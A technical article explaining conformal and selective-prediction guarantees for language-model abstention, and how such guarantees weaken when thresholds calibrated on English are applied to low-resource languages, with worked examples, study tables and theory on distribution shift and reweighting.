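# Abstention guarantees for language models when the input language changes

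## What a guarantee about abstention promises

In work on language models, abstention means withholding an answer, or passing the question to a person, because the model is likely to be wrong. Usually, the model gives its answer a confidence score, and the system shows the answer only if the score is above a fixed threshold. Conformal prediction and selective prediction are two families of statistical methods that choose this threshold using labelled examples (questions with known answers). They come with a proof that some error rate will stay below a chosen level on later questions.

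The proof assumes that later questions resemble the labelled ones. Labelled examples exist mostly in English and a few other languages, but people use the same models in many more, so a threshold set on English questions may be applied to questions in Somali or Amharic. Whether the guarantee still means anything in those languages depends first on what it guaranteed in English. This is easy to get wrong because several different quantities are called "coverage" or "reliability", and a paper can prove a bound on one but present it as a bound on another.

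### Abstention and policy refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to error. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish safety refusal, where a model declines a harmful or disallowed request although it could comply, from epistemic abstention, where it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. It may lack that basis because evidence is missing, for example, or because the question rests on a false premise. Below, "policy refusal" means declining on grounds of harm, and "abstention" means declining because an answer is likely to be wrong.

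*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention more loosely, as any refusal to answer, including refusals because of potential harm. Its formal scheme has separate functions for whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is in its answer, and whether the query and answer accord with human values. If any function returns zero, the model abstains fully. The designer chooses a rule for values in between, and some systems use thresholds to turn the result into a yes or no.

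The guarantees discussed here concern only the confidence function. They also spare the evaluator from having to decide whether a reply was an abstention, which is difficult in free-text studies. The automatic judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025) has instructions to accept as abstentions both "I don't know" and replies that point out a problem in the question. A threshold avoids this ambiguity because the system either releases the answer or withholds it.

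A threshold on a probability can also govern policy refusal. Guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts and replies, estimate the probability that a text is unsafe, and the operator blocks any text whose probability is above a cut-off. Such a cut-off can come with a guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets a cut-off for a model that flags toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages in several languages, so that it should flag no more than 10% of non-toxic text; the model then caught 70% of the toxic comments. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for abstention, but the probabilities measure different things, and a bound on wrongly blocked comments gives no information about wrong answers. An engineer also cannot adjust either abstention or refusal and assume that the other stays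 the same. When Lim and colleagues edited the internal activations of three models to suppress abstention, the models answered between 72% and 100% of a set of harmful prompts.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has much text and labelled data for training and testing models, and a low-resource language has little. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts roughly 2,500 languages into six classes, based on the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and on Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. The top class has seven languages, including English, Spanish, German, Japanese and French, with 2.5 billion speakers. The bottom class has 2,191 languages, or 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers and no presence in any of the resources counted. Another 222 languages, including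 Bhojpuri and Navajo, have some unlabelled text and almost no labelled data. Zulu, Indonesian and Korean are in successively higher classes in between.

The number of speakers explains little of this. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. One had 2 million Wikipedia articles and the other had 5,500. Their counts are now old, but researchers still use the classes. *Structural Silence* (2026) places Bengali in the middle, with a fair amount of work on translation and sentiment but very little on understanding code.

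Scarce text and scarce labels cause separate problems. A model tends to make more mistakes in a language with little text, so there are more answers it should abstain from. Having few labels leaves little data for setting a threshold in that language, which is why people borrow one from English.

### Split conformal prediction on a multiple-choice question

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The split version, now the most widely used, followed in 2002. It needs a trained model and a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. It works well for multiple-choice questions because one can read off the probability a language model assigns to each option letter and rescale these probabilities to sum to one.

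Suppose there are 19 calibration questions with four options each, and the tolerated error level, written α, is 10%.

1. For each calibration question, compute a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the less plausible the model finds an answer. Here it is one minus the probability of the correct option. If the model gave the correct option 0.92, the score is 0.08; if it gave it 0.07, the score is 0.93.
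2. Sort the scores and take as threshold the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 19 this is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, or the second largest. Say it is 0.77.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose own score is at most 0.77, that is, every option with a probability of at least 0.23. These options form the prediction set.

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.52, 0.27, 0.14 and 0.07 to the four options of a new question, the prediction set contains two options. For a question with probabilities of 0.81, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.03, the set contains one option.

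The 90% comes from ranking the new question's score among the 19 calibration scores. The new score is one minus the probability of the correct option, which is not yet known. If the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The prediction set misses the correct option only when the new score exceeds the 18th smallest calibration score and so has rank 19 or 20. The probability of this is 2/20. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) states the general theorem that the set contains the correct answer with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), here between 90% and 95%. The share of questions whose prediction set contains the correct answer is the set coverage.

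By the same arithmetic, a 90% guarantee needs at least nine labeled calibration examples. With eight, step 2 requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe set is the one that contains every option.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were noise, the method would still reach its target by returning a large random selection of the options. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found that real systems can come close to this. She applied the procedure, with the same score, to two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat (a model extended for Arabic), using 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. Set coverage came within 0.006 of its target in all 24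 settings. At the 90% target, however, the average set contained 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 78% in Arabic, and 86% and 89% for Jais. Sets drawn at random would need to contain 90% of the options. The two exams differ in subject and level, so the gap between English and Arabic does not measure the effect of language.

Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, turn a prediction set into a decision with a one-option rule, under which the model answers only if the set holds exactly one option and otherwise abstains. The model therefore also abstains when the set is empty, which can happen when the model is accurate and the threshold is strict as a result. In Mariya's experiment, with probabilities rescaled to reduce overconfidence, the rule would have let Qwen answer 23% of the English questions and 5% of the Arabic ones. Jais would have answered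 1% of the English questions and 0.2% of the Arabic ones.

### Three promises that sound alike

A system built in this way invites three different claims about its errors:

- Set coverage: for at least 90% of questions, the prediction set contains the correct answer.
- Error over all traffic: of all the questions that arrive, at most 10% receive a wrong automatic answer.
- Selective error: of the questions the system answers, at most a chosen share receive a wrong answer.

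The theorem guarantees set coverage. Vangala and Navya show that, under the one-option rule, the bound on error over all traffic follows in one step. A wrong automatic answer can occur only when a one-option set misses the correct option. Every such case is a failure of set coverage, and set coverage fails on at most 10% of questions.

The conformal threshold limits error over all traffic to 10%, but it does not guarantee the same limit on selective error, the share of answered questions that the system gets wrong. Error over all traffic equals selective error times the answer rate, which is the share of questions that the system answers without abstaining. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets 60% of those wrong errs on 6% of its traffic, which is within the limit even though most of the answers users receive are wrong. Any system with an answer rate of 10% or less satisfies the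 bound even if every answer it gives is wrong. More generally, the threshold caps selective error at 10% divided by the answer rate, which is 20% for a system that answers half its questions.

Published results contain cases of this kind. Vangala and Navya trained classifiers for African-language news topics and tweet sentiment. One of the policies they tried was a pooled threshold, estimated from the calibration data of all the training languages together. The table below shows two of their languages under that policy, along with Mariya's figures for Qwen. The last column is the answer rate multiplied by the selective error.

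| Case | Source | Answer rate | Selective error | Error over all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English medical questions | Mariya | 23.4% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen, Arabic medical questions | Mariya | 4.9% | 21.9% | 1.1% |
| Oromo tweets, pooled threshold | Vangala and Navya | 9.3% | 66.2% | 6.2% |
| Somali news, pooled threshold | Vangala and Navya | 90.5% | 20.5% | 18.6% |

Qwen is the clearest case because its calibration and test questions came from the same exam and set coverage held as promised. Its one-option answers were still wrong more than 10% of the time in both languages. For Oromo, a language absent from the classifier's training data, two answers in three were wrong, the rate expected from guessing among three labels. The error over all inputs still looks acceptable because the system answered so few of them. The Somali results exceed both limits.

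Vangala and Navya switch between the two claims. Their abstract describes the goal as a cap on selective error, meaning errors among the labels that the system assigns on its own, but the inequality they prove caps error over all traffic. That cap may be enough for an operator who has to budget for the total number of mistakes. Selective error is what matters to a patient or a newspaper reader, who sees only the answers that the system gave. Capping it is also the stronger guarantee, because a selective error of at most 10% keeps error over all traffic at or below 10% at any answer rate.

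### Answer rate and selective error

Selective prediction is much the older field, and it starts directly from selective error. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recounts that C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule for abstentions with a fixed penalty in 1957, and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention, the rule is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8 and the rule gives the same decision at probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96.

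It is often hard to choose a numerical penalty for abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car handing control back to its driver. The alternative is to set a maximum selective error and answer as many questions as that limit allows. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both this approach and the reverse, which sets a minimum answer rate and minimizes selective error.

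Both versions amount to picking a point on a single curve. Sort the test questions from most to least confident, answer only the top fifth, and record the error rate among them; then do the same for the top two fifths, and so on until the system answers everything. Plotted against the share answered, these error rates form the risk–coverage curve. "Risk" here is selective error, and "coverage" is the answer rate. In Mariya's study the selective error at five points on the curve was:

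| Answer rate | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 43.9% | 38.6% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% | 44.3% | 35.4% |
| Jais, English | 63.1% | 61.5% | 59.0% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 69.2% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 54.3% |

A deployer who accepts 10% selective error could get it from Qwen in English by leaving four in five questions unanswered. At the same abstention rate in Arabic, more than a third of Qwen's answers are still wrong, as are more than half of Jais's.

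"Coverage" means set coverage in conformal papers and the answer rate in selective-prediction papers. The two can differ greatly. Jais on Arabic had a set coverage of 90% but, under the one-option rule, an answer rate of 0.2%. Someone who read "90% coverage" as "answers 90% of questions" would overestimate the answer rate by a factor of several hundred.

A curve measured on one sample of questions can't guarantee an error rate, because another sample would give a somewhat different curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv provide a guarantee with a procedure that takes a labelled sample, a target error and a failure probability δ. It returns a threshold and an upper bound on selective error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The target is guaranteed with that probability when the bound does not exceed it. On the image benchmark ImageNet, they could guarantee an error of 2% with probability 99.9%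 while answering almost 60% of cases, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. Selective error needs its own test because, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain, it does not have to fall as the threshold rises, since a stricter threshold can remove correct answers and leave the most confident mistakes in place.

### Calibration and ranking

Two summary numbers recur in studies of confidence, and only one of them bears on how much a system gains by abstaining.

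Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Answers are sorted into bins of similar confidence, and ECE is the average absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

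A model that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and reports a confidence of 0.60 on every one has an ECE of zero, because all the answers fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy. Its AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can reduce its selective error below 40%, because every threshold accepts either all the answers or none. A second model might also get 60 of 100 right but report 0.99 on every correct answer and 0.95 on every wrong one. Its mean confidence is then 0.974 against an accuracy of 0.60, so it is badly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.37. But its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.97 accepts all 60 correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

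Jais on Arabic comes close to the first model. Its raw ECE was 0.31, and Mariya reduced it to 0.04 by temperature scaling, which divides all the model's log-scores by one number fitted on labelled data. After that, 98% of the test questions had confidences in two bins centred near 0.27 and 0.33, which is about the right confidence for a guess. The AUROC was 0.579. Temperature scaling could not have improved the ranking, because Mariya measured confidence for the AUROC as the margin between the two best log-scores, and dividing every log-score by the same number doesn't change the order of the margins.

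When a threshold is chosen from labelled examples, only the ranking given by the confidence score matters, and Geifman and El-Yaniv require nothing more of the score. Calibration matters when the score is treated as the probability that an answer is correct, as in Chow's rule. Qwen gave a raw confidence above 0.99 to 69% of the English questions but answered only 66% of those correctly, so a deployer who applied Chow's rule with a cut-off of 0.8 would have released many wrong answers while believing that at least 80% of the released answers were correct.

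Guard models, which are used for policy refusal, also show a gap between how well they separate safe from unsafe text and how reliable their confidence is. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that even the best-calibrated guard it tested had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at separating safe from unsafe text, but their stated confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average ECE, at about 8.8%.

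### What "marginal" means

Conformal papers call their guarantee marginal, which means that it holds on average. There are two averages in it.

One average is over possible calibration sets. The 90% in the worked example is the mean coverage over all the sets of 19 questions that could have been drawn, but a deployer has only one of them. For a given calibration set, the true set coverage is a fixed number near 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates show how it varies across draws. For 19 examples and a 10% error level, it follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The true set coverage is below 90% in about 42% of draws and below 80% in about 8%. With 1,000 calibration examples it typically falls between 88% and 92%, so they advise using about that many, and that many labeled examples are easy to find in English.

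The guarantee also averages over questions. Angelopoulos and Bates, and Campos and colleagues, note that coverage can't be guaranteed for each individual question without further assumptions, so misses can be concentrated in any group of questions. In Mariya's Arabic data, Qwen's set coverage was on target overall but 78% on surgery questions. Miss rates also differ by set size, which explains the disappointing one-option answers. About 40% of Qwen's Arabic sets contained every option and so could not miss. The remaining sets needed to contain the correct answer only about 84% of the time for overall coverage to reach 90%, and the one-option sets contained it 78% of the time.

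A coverage guarantee is an average over all questions, so it need not hold within each language. If 90% of the traffic is in English and 10% in Amharic, set coverage can be 90% even if the sets always contain the correct answer in English and never do in Amharic. If the calibration set contained no Amharic, exchangeability fails for the Amharic questions, and the theorem guarantees no coverage for them, even on average.

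## Theory: why a guarantee set in one language can fail in another

The proof behind split conformal prediction uses exchangeability only to establish that the new question's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n calibration scores, and the rest of the proof is counting. The model was trained on other data, so each nonconformity score depends only on its own example, and if the examples are exchangeable, the scores are too. Swapping the new score with any calibration score then leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so every rank is equally likely. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) describe the rank in *Robust Validation* as "uniform" on 1, …, n + 1, provided ties are broken at random.

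A calibration set in several languages can satisfy this assumption. If every example, old or new, comes from the same mix of 90% English and 10% Amharic, the new question's language doesn't depend on its position in the sequence. The assumption fails when language does depend on position, as when n English questions precede one in Amharic. Swapping the first and last questions then changes the sequence's distribution, because Amharic now comes first. The Amharic score can then be more likely to take some ranks than others. If the model tends to give correct Amharic options a low probability, the score will rank 19th or 20th out of 20 more often than the two times in twenty that the proof allows for.

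### Coverage in the new language

Suppose the English threshold is 0.77, as in the worked example above, so the prediction set keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.23. The set contains the correct option exactly when that option's score is at most 0.77. Set coverage in any language is therefore F(q), the share of correct-answer scores at or below the threshold q, where F is the cumulative distribution of those scores in that language. Calibration on English chooses q so that F(q) is about 90% for English, but it does not constrain F(q) for other languages.

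Here is an invented case with 100 questions in each of two languages:

| Probability the model gives the correct option | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 52 | 30 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 21 | 22 |
| 0.23 to 0.50 | 17 | 26 |
| Below 0.23 | 10 | 22 |

Set coverage is 90% in English and 78% in the other language. Under the one-option rule, the cap on wrong automatic answers as a share of all traffic rises with the miss rate, from 10% to 22%. To restore 90% coverage, the deployer would have to lower the cut-off from 0.23 until the correct option scored below it on only ten of the hundred questions. This would also let more wrong options into the sets, and the deployer would need the correct answers to find the new cut-off.

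Coverage can also go up. Suppose the model doesn't understand the new language and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. Every option passes the 0.23 cut-off, so every set contains all four and coverage is 100%, but the system never answers a question. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't break coverage, which fails when the model is confidently wrong and gives the correct option a probability below 0.23. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) notes that, without further assumptions, one cannot tell in advance whether a departure from exchangeability will push coverage above or below its target.

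### Different text, different answers, a weaker model

A change of language usually alters several things at once. People ask about other subjects and write in other styles, the correct answers may come in different proportions, and the model may do worse on the same content. Any of these changes can break exchangeability. Each leaves different things unchanged, and any correction to the guarantee has to rely on what stays the same.

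Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of the correct answer, given the input, unchanged. For example, prediction sets might contain the correct answer for 95% of short factual questions and 75% of long case descriptions. English calibration data with three short questions for every long one would then give 90% coverage. If long descriptions make up 85% of the questions in another language, coverage there would be 78%. This shift violates the assumption that all inputs come from one distribution. Cauchois and colleagues found that on nine regression datasets, intervals built for 95% coverage often fell short after even small artificial shifts in the inputs. Because the relation between input and answer stays the same under covariate shift, a deployer can in principle reweight the English examples to match the mix of questions in the other language.

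In label shift, the reverse case, the proportions of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer are distributed as before. For example, a sentiment classifier's sets might contain the true label for 96% of non-negative tweets and 72% of negative ones. If a quarter of the tweets are negative, coverage is 90%. In a language where three quarters are negative, because people use the platform mostly to complain, coverage is 78%. The guarantee fails because it assumes a common distribution of answers. A fairly simple precaution is to set a separate threshold for each label. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to do this so that coverage reaches 90% among both negative and non-negative tweets, and therefore in any mixture of the two.

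A model that does worse on the same content is harder to deal with. Suppose someone translates an English exam into Amharic. The subjects and answer key stay the same, yet the model may give the correct options the lower probabilities in the right-hand column of the table. This breaks the assumption that a question's content determines its score in the same way in both languages. Weights based on subject matter would all equal one, so they would correct nothing. Weights based on the text itself would also fail, because reweighting requires that every kind of input in the target data could also occur in the calibration data (Pournaderi, 2026, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*). No English question could have come from a distribution of Amharic text, so there are no calibration examples to give more weight.

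Coverage falls to 78% in all three invented cases, so a measured drop does not by itself identify the cause. Parallel items narrow it down because they hold subjects and answers fixed, so the drop must come from the model's handling of the language or from the translation. In ordinary traffic, the causes occur together. Cauchois and colleagues doubt that pure covariate shift is any more plausible in practice than other kinds of shift, and it seems even less plausible when the language changes.

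### How much coverage can be lost

Barber and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that holds for any kind of shift. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Their method gives each calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the analyst has to choose without looking at the data. It adds an infinite score with weight 1 to stand for the new question, and takes the 1 − α quantile of the weighted scores as the threshold. With all weights equal to 1 this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Let S be the list of all n + 1 true scores, including the new one, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new example and calibration example i have traded places. Then

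set coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ · d(S, Sⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where d is the total variation distance. Under exchangeability a swap changes nothing, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns. If the examples are independent, d(S, Sⁱ) is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the distribution of calibration score i and that of the new score.

The bound can be loose. For the two columns of the table, t is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, or 0.22, assuming that the scores do not also differ within the rows. The formula then gives a maximum loss of 39 percentage points, which would reduce coverage to 51%, but the actual loss is 12 points. If all the calibration data are in English, a shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Coverage is the probability that the new score is at or below the threshold, and that probability cannot differ between the two languages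 by more than t, so the loss is at most 22 points.

Weights become useful once there are some labels in the new language. With 1,000 English examples, 50 Amharic ones and the same t, equal weights leave a possible loss of 37 points. Giving each English example a weight of 0.02 and each Amharic example a weight of 1 reduces it to 11 points, but also reduces the effective sample size and usually makes the sets larger. Barber and colleagues remark that setting every weight to zero removes the loss completely but produces a set that excludes nothing.

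A deployer without Amharic labels cannot calculate any of this, because the score is one minus the probability of the correct option, and only the labels show which option is correct. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the distance cannot be estimated in practice. Suppose that in two languages the model always gives one option a probability of 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each. That option is correct 95% of the time in the first language and 60% in the second. Unlabelled questions give the deployer exactly the same probabilities in both languages, even though set coverage is 95% in the first and 60% in the second.

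The distance between the texts themselves can be measured without labels, but it does not yield a useful guarantee. A simple program can tell Amharic script from English, so the distance is practically 1, and the bound then allows coverage to fall to zero. Barber and colleagues concede that if new data bear no resemblance to the calibration data, no method, including theirs, can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

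### One threshold for all languages or one for each

If labels exist in several languages, the easiest approach is to pool them into one calibration set and compute a single threshold. When the mix of languages matches the traffic, exchangeability holds and the theorem applies to the traffic as a whole. But 90% coverage overall can combine 92% on nine tenths of the traffic with 72% on the remaining tenth. A team that watches only the overall figure will see a system that meets its target, while speakers of the smaller language get sets that omit the correct answer 3.5 times as often as everyone else. Vovk gives an example of a 5% error rate made up of 10% for men and zero for women, and observes that both groups could object to calling 5% the probability of error.

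A pooled threshold can protect a small language if it is strict enough. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show that if the overall miss rate is at most αδ, then the miss rate is at most α in every group that makes up at least δ of the traffic, because a group's misses are only part of the total. For a language with 10% of the traffic, a 90% guarantee therefore requires an overall level of 99%. For a language with 1%, it requires 99.9%, which takes at least 999 calibration examples and makes the prediction sets larger for English speakers too.

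The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each language, which is a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction. It works like the ordinary method, but ranks the new question's score only against calibration scores from the same language. Vovk proves that the probability of a miss is then at most α within each language. Exchangeability has to hold only within each language, so the guarantee still holds if Amharic traffic doubles from one month to the next.

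The guarantee applies to the categories the system uses to choose the threshold. If software identifies the language, the guarantee covers questions that the software classifies as Amharic, which may include some in Tigrinya, a related language that uses the same script. The labeled examples within each language must also resemble the questions met in use. Labeled examples from an Amharic school exam do not support a guarantee for Amharic medical questions.

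Setting a separate threshold for each language requires labelled examples in that language, and more than the minimum of nine for a 90% guarantee, because the threshold from any one calibration set may cover too little. Vovk also gives conditions under which the deployed threshold reaches its target with a chosen confidence. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the exact condition requires at least 29 labelled examples, with the largest of the 29 scores as the threshold. This threshold falls short only if all 29 scores land in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With more labels, the threshold can be less extreme. Vovk also proves a cruder bound for n examples, under which the true miss rate exceeds its nominal level by at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is about 12 percentage points for 100 examples and 4 for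 1,000.

### Why a guarantee for every question is out of reach

An average within Amharic can hide poor coverage on some questions, just as an average over languages can hide poor coverage in one language. Vovk proves that guaranteeing 90% coverage on each question separately is impossible in any useful form when inputs vary continuously and the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of the data.

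The reason is that an exact input never recurs, so no number of calibration examples will include it. Without assumptions about smoothness, the answer to this input might behave quite differently from the answers to similar inputs. Any option could therefore be correct, so the method must include each one with a probability of at least 90%. With four options, the expected size of the set is at least 3.6. Returning all four options nine times out of ten and the empty set otherwise gives the same expected size without any model. For numerical predictions, the intervals have infinite expected length, a result recounted in the 2019 paper by Barber and colleagues.

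The theorem does not apply to inputs that have a positive probability of recurring, and because text is discrete, some prompts do. A question that thousands of people send word for word could have its own threshold. Most prompts are too rare for that, but each language includes many prompts, so a guarantee is possible for each language though not for each question.

An intermediate guarantee would require 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the traffic, without listing the subgroups. For continuous inputs, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than the strict pooled threshold described above, set at level 1 − αδ. If the groups are named in advance, their method can compute a threshold for each one, even if the groups overlap. It then applies the highest threshold among the groups an input belongs to, so a surgery question in Amharic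 would get the higher of the Amharic and surgery thresholds. This gives reasonably small prediction sets as long as the collection of groups is simple relative to the number of labelled examples. A low-resource language soon runs out of labelled examples if every combination of language and subject needs its own guarantee.

### What can be promised without labels

A deployer can offer a guarantee for a language with no labelled examples only by assuming something about how that language relates to others, or by collecting correct answers during use.

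**A limit on the size of the shift.** Cauchois and colleagues assume that the distribution of scores in use lies within a chosen distance ρ of the distribution in the calibration data, and they set the threshold for the worst case within that distance. One distance they consider is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (new probability of a score / old probability − 1)², taken over the old distribution. If coverage in English is β, coverage after the shift can then fall as low as β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)). The shift in the table has a ρ of about 0.14, so coverage of 90% in English could fall to 74%, and it actually fell to 78%. To guarantee 90% in the worst case, the deployer has to set the English threshold at a level of about 97.8%, plus a small correction for the finite sample. This makes the sets larger in every language that uses the threshold.

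The theorem is sound, but using it requires a value for ρ. That value could be calculated from the table only because the table includes correct answers. Cauchois and colleagues suggest finding regions of the calibration data where scores are unusually bad and guarding against a shift of that size, a procedure they call heuristic. But regions of English data are a poor guide to how badly a model reads Amharic. The worst result among other labeled languages might be a better guide, though still a guess. A moderate underestimate of ρ has a limited effect on the guarantee. For example, with ρ set at 0.08 when the true value is 0.14, the same formula still guarantees about 88%.

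**Languages as draws from a population.** *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) studies predictions for a new group when the data come in groups, such as repeated observations on each of several patients. Applied to languages, the method assumes that the languages with labels and the new language are random draws from one population. It picks one labelled question at random from each of k languages. These k questions and a question in the new language are exchangeable, so conformal prediction works with k in place of n. A 90% guarantee requires more than nine languages, and the method discards nearly all the data. Averaging over many such random picks makes the result more stable but lowers the provable level from 90% to 80%, although coverage in the paper's simulations stayed near 90% or above.

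Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use every example and keep the full guarantee. With K calibration languages, each language gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its questions, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score. Coverage for a question in a new language is then at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1) if no two scores are equal. The upper bound depends on the number of languages, not the number of questions in each. With nine languages and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, even with a thousand questions per language. With 99 languages and no tied scores, coverage is between 90% and 92%.

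This guarantee is again an average, now over the languages that might have been drawn. Coverage of 95% in nine new languages out of ten and 45% in the tenth would satisfy it, so it doesn't guarantee coverage for Amharic in particular. The assumption is also doubtful for the languages that most need the guarantee. Languages with labelled test questions have them because they have institutions, money and written text behind them, which most languages lack, so they are not a random sample of languages. The assumption would be easier to defend within a narrower population, such as low-resource languages of one region, if someone had labelled questions in ten or more of them.

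Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), make no assumption about the shift and adjust the threshold as the correct answers become known. According to Barber and colleagues, the method compares the coverage achieved so far with the target, then changes the error level used for the next question. In a simple version with a 10% target error rate, each miss (a set that leaves out the correct answer) lowers the error level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.1. The level stops drifting only when one set in ten misses. If the deployer starts with an English threshold in a language where coverage is 78%, the level falls at first by an average of 0.12 points per question, so a correction of several points takes dozens of questions.

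The resulting guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it applies to average coverage over the whole stream of questions, not to the chance that the next set contains the correct answer. As with a pooled threshold, a mostly English stream can average 90% coverage while Amharic stays at 72%. Each language therefore needs its own running correction, which will be slow for a language with little traffic.

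The larger drawback is that the system has to learn the correct answer after each reply, so the deployer has to collect labels during use. Abstention makes that feedback uneven. When the system passes a question to a person, the person's answer supplies the label, but when the system answers by itself, a user who didn't know the answer may never notice that it was wrong. The deployer then has no record of the errors that the threshold is meant to prevent.

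## Theory and tests: reweighting English calibration data

Deployed systems receive plenty of questions in low-resource languages, but correct answers are expensive to collect. Reweighting uses these unlabelled questions to decide how much each example in the English calibration set should count, so that the weighted set resembles the questions people ask in the new language. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues worked out the conformal version in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), and most later methods build on it.

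### The weighted threshold

Suppose the n English examples and one new example lie in a bag, with nothing to show which one is new. If all of them came from the same distribution, each would be the new one with probability 1/(n + 1), which is the ranking argument behind ordinary split conformal prediction. Under covariate shift the odds are uneven. Let r(x) be the density ratio of question x, that is, how much more likely x is in the target data than in the English data. Because the correct answer given the question has the same distribution in both, only this ratio distinguishes one arrangement of the bag from another, and

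probability that example k is the new one = r(xₖ) / Σ r(xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all n + 1 examples. The new score is therefore a draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities, so it lies at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. The new score itself is missing, and the method puts infinity in its place, which can raise the threshold but never lower it.

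For a new question x, the deployer gives calibration score i a mass of rᵢ / (Σrⱼ + r(x)), where the sum covers only the calibration examples. The deployer places the remaining mass, r(x) / (Σrⱼ + r(x)), at infinity. The threshold is the smallest value with at least 1 − α of the mass at or below it. If every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary rule.

In the earlier example of short and long questions, coverage fell from 90% to 78% because long questions, which the prediction sets miss more often, rose from 25% of the English calibration set to 85% of the traffic in the other language. The correction weights each English example by the density ratio, which is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2 for a short question and 0.85/0.25 = 3.4 for a long one. Among 1,000 English examples, the 750 short ones then have a total weight of 150 and the 250 long ones a total of 850. Because 22% of this weight lies above the old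 threshold, the correction raises the threshold until only 10% does.

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, (Σrᵢ)² / Σrᵢ², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information. Here it is about 342, because most of the English examples get very little weight.

The guarantee requires the calibration data to cover all of the target traffic, since otherwise some ratios are infinite. It also requires a pure covariate shift, in which the distribution of x changes but the distribution of the answer given x does not. If x is the full text of the question, the distribution of the nonconformity score given x also stays the same, because the model computes the score from the text and the answer. If x is only a summary of the text, such as its subject or length, the guarantee needs the stronger assumption that the score has the same distribution given that summary.

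### Estimating the density ratio

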